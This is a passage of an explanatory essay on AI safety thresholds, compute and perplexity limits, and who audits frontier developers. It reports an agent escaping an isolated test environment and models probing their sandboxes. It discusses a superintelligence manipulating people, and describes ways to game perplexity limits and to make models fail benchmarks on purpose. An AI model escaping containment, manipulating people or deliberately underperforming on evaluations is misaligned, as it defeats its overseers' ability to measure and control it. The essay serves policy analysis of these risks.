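This is a problem for the idea that misalignment matters mainly at the highest levels. A defender of Morris and colleagues could reply that the harm was small, as one would expect from their scale, and that these models may already be at the Exceptional level in computer security. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the danger depends on a particular skill rather than the system's overall grade.

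The incidents also show that behaviour can go unnoticed even when people could understand it. One of the four serious incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed those and found only the same four serious incidents.

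AI already does much of the work of overseeing AI because there is so much to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. The check blocks such an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The person still makes decisions, but only about the cases the check finds.

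### Partnership and final control

If people will eventually be unable to judge what the most capable AI systems do, they could try to build systems that deserve trust, or keep enough power to stop those systems. Zeng and colleagues mostly favour trust. They argue that aligning a superintelligence with fixed human values will not work, because it would be able, and probably willing, to revise those values. They propose that people and AI instead develop shared values together, which they call "super co-alignment".

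Zeng and colleagues want AI systems to have a sense of self and something like empathy, so that they care about the effects of their actions instead of merely following rules. They argue that developers should start early, while people can still control the systems, much as parents teach a child before it grows up. In their proposal, people would also have duties, including respect for an AI system's privacy, but would keep external oversight and make the final decisions.

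Their proposal assumes that AI will become powerful enough for one-sided control to fail, and that good treatment and early training will make it trustworthy. They acknowledge that there is no guarantee of this, and that a system that understands people's thoughts and feelings could use that understanding to manipulate them. Empathy might prevent such manipulation, but researchers would still face the oversight problem of telling real concern from a good imitation.

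Shared values are also harder to use as a test of alignment. Under ordinary alignment, developers have a reason to correct a system that disagrees with people, but under co-alignment, people may be the ones who should change their minds. Sometimes that would be right, since human values have often been cruel. But a superintelligence could be far more persuasive than the people negotiating with it, and they might come to agree with it without being able to judge whether they should.

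People who insist on final control over AI start with less trust in it. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", for example, must remain subordinate to people. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a superintelligent agent with much weaker ones in several scenarios. Adding chokepoints reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the weakest one from 77-fold to 18-fold in a digital scenario, and from 82-fold to 43-fold in a physical one. This supports the idea that people can limit a system by controlling what it needs, but an 18-fold advantage is still large, and the result depends on the system being unable to get around the chokepoints.

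Final control therefore assumes that people will still have the power to refuse or stop a system, and that they will know when they need to. A veto is of little use to somebody who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, and a company that refuses plans it does not understand may lose out to competitors. This approach also requires some trust in AI. Developers who use AI to monitor other AI have to trust the monitor, and DeepMind's bootstrapping depends on each generation making an honest effort to align the next.

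For now the two views recommend many of the same things, because both want people to supervise AI while people still can. They differ on when the relationship between people and AI should change. Zeng and colleagues intend their shared values only for systems that have reached AGI or superintelligence, because less capable systems could not help design them. Someone who accepts Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has arrived would therefore have a reason to start designing those values with AI now, but would lose that reason if they applied a stricter definition to the same system.

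## Levels that trigger safeguards

Several AI companies grade each model by the harm it could help cause, without first having to settle whether it is AGI. The grade determines what the company must do, such as strengthen filters, protect the model better against theft or halt training. These schemes began as voluntary company policies. GovAI reports that they have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

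### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with a microbe. A biosafety level depends on how much harm the microbe could do, however simple it is. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, likewise graded AI systems by the harm they could do. It put a program that only plays chess at ASL-1, the level for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, even though the best chess programs beat every human player. The chatbots of the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

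Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The September 2025 version has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and exploratory levels for misalignment. DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds so that staff can prepare before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025.

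The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

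Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 loosened that commitment in February 2026, and Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July.

| Company and version | What reaching a threshold calls for | What an earlier version promised |
|---|---|---|
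| Anthropic, July 2026 | A strong argument that the model is safe, as a recommendation to all developers | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards (May 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Tighter security, and a reviewed safety case before release | Tests each time effective computing power grew sixfold (May 2024) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | No release of a model still graded above Medium after safeguards (December 2023) |

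GovAI defends Anthropic's change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow. That is reasonable, but a threshold constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it as its models approach it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new versions of its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but they make it harder to compare grades from one report to the next.

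### From a test to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for a biological threshold. Developers ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This test measures how much the model helps people, whereas Google DeepMind's grid compares the model's performance with that of "skilled adults". A model could therefore be dangerous because it greatly helps an undergraduate, even if it would be no help to a virologist.

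Anthropic ran a related trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, participants with ordinary internet access scored an average of 25% for their written plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those who also had Claude scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 points, so the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

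Interpreting such a result still took judgment, because someone who writes a good plan for a weapon may lack the laboratory skills to make it. Anthropic considered the trial alongside other tests and decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although the tests had not shown that it had. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for earlier models. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution on 22 May 2025.

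This brought in two kinds of safeguard. Classifiers, separate AI models that scan conversations, were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Security measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, would protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by making it harder for a thief to steal them and run the model without the classifiers.

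A precautionary rule makes sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. Blocking a biologist's harmless question is a nuisance, while helping with one successful attack could lead to thousands of deaths. But the rule becomes less informative as models improve. If developers can no longer rule out the danger for any leading model, all of them get the same grade, even though some may be much more dangerous than others.

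Anthropic has since become more confident that the danger is real. In September 2026 it graded Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 (meaningful help with known weapons). That month it also said it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could support developing biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This shows that the safeguards caught some suspicious use, but not how much they missed.

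Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors' conversations for 11 months. Contractors are easier to trace than members of the public, so the risk was probably lower than one would expect from 133 million chats. Still, outsiders who knew that a model had ASL-3 safeguards could not have known about this gap.

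### Dangerous long before AGI

A model's danger grade can be far above its general grade. For example, a model might give excellent advice on growing viruses but be worse than the median skilled adult at most other tasks. It would be only Emerging AGI on Morris and colleagues' grid, but it could cross the CB-1 threshold.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Fourteen months later, Greg Brockman announced that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. By OpenAI's own standard, a government that waited for AGI before requiring biological safeguards would have acted too late.

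Conversely, a system could excel at translation, accounting and teaching but contain no more information about weapons than a school textbook. It would need few safeguards against biological misuse, though its autonomy might create other risks.

### Training compute as a substitute

Testing for dangerous abilities is slow, and the final tests need a finished model. Lawmakers have therefore often used training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, to trigger safeguards. Developers can estimate it before training starts. For example, 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

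The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a small specialised model could be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

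On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on the higher threshold by disclosing that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used considerably fewer, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

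Better algorithms allow a model to be near the frontier even when its training compute is below the threshold. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic improvements make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would achieve as much as a run 27 times as large would have in late 2023. Models below a fixed threshold could therefore become more capable every year. Lowering the threshold by two-thirds each year would compensate, but it would gradually cover small companies and university laboratories.

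Outsiders also struggle to measure compute, so a regulator would need the companies' records. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, but notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

The weakness of compute limits is more serious for treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to limit training by compute and track AI chips, but acknowledges that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips each year, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Compute is more useful for choosing which models to test than for judging which are dangerous.

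### A shared limit on superintelligence

A company that stops at its own threshold may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

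Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

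For a scale, they favour perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict text. The model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers take the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, in text it has not seen before, and calculate

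log-perplexity = –(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, is lower when a model predicts tokens better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, so a log-perplexity of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), but does not know what they will be. Companies would commit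 not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A step from 0.70 to 0.68 on this scale raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token only from 49.7% to 50.7%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new pace, that step would take under seven weeks instead of 11 months, which leaves little time to design a safeguard after seeing what the latest model can do.

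### What perplexity leaves out

Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, but no perplexity score naturally corresponds to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time, which nobody considered superintelligent. Companies would have to use other tests to find out how far ahead of people a model with a given log-perplexity is, and the answer could change with each new training method.

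The relationship between pretraining loss and capability has already changed once. Reasoning models improved largely through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between them, more than doubled GPT-4's score on the Hendrycks test. A perplexity limit set in 2023 might have permitted all that progress.

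Different companies' figures are also hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total log-loss of 1.4. The average loss per token is 0.70 if one company's system splits the word into two tokens, and 0.47 if the other's splits it into three. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a common limit than they were. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to use the same test text, and OpenAI's comes from its own software.

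### How a developer could cheat

A developer can make a model score worse on perplexity without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains one.

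A developer could do this less obviously by training its model to give a probability of one in a billion to 1% of the tokens that actually come next. The model's average loss would rise by about 0.2, which would cancel more than a year of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. The developer could later train the model to stop doing this.

Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden ability. Some changes would be harder to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen the model's ordinary perplexity.

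Kaplan, quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also objects that if the rules limit only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning. The rules would allow this, and Kaplan thinks it may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for more of this later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit.

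The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, reflects gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that cheating on it would hurt a developer more, presumably because a model that fails benchmarks on purpose is harder to sell. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks and make their models look better than they are. A company under a limit would instead want its model to look weaker, so auditors would need to look for deliberate failure. Developers also need a finished model to calculate the index, but they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be.

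Any limit on what companies build may also lead them to keep discovering better training methods without using them. AI could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, although that would be harder to check than a model's score.

They support the proposal anyway. They argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and that regulators could lift the limit gradually. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and amend the standard. The limit is incomplete because it misses reinforcement learning, but they see this as a reason to add other limits. Despite the objections, Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute.

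### Who would do the measuring

If each company checked its own compliance with a limit, the least careful company would have an advantage. Larsen and colleagues want a third party to run the tests, and think it could easily assemble a shared set of test text. Getting access to unreleased models and permission to publish the findings would be harder.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful precedent. METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, because an inspector who published a company's best methods would undermine the slowdown. But it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence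 behind it. A public body could partly solve this problem by letting several inspectors see the same confidential evidence and publish separate verdicts.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its internal risk teams have. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking three things besides models' abilities: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power among uses.

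The last could itself become a limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. Inspectors would check records of what the company's chips were doing, so they would not need a scale of intelligence. But they would have to decide which research improves capabilities and which improves safety, and companies would have a strong reason to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method could not handle such mislabeling, but that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%.
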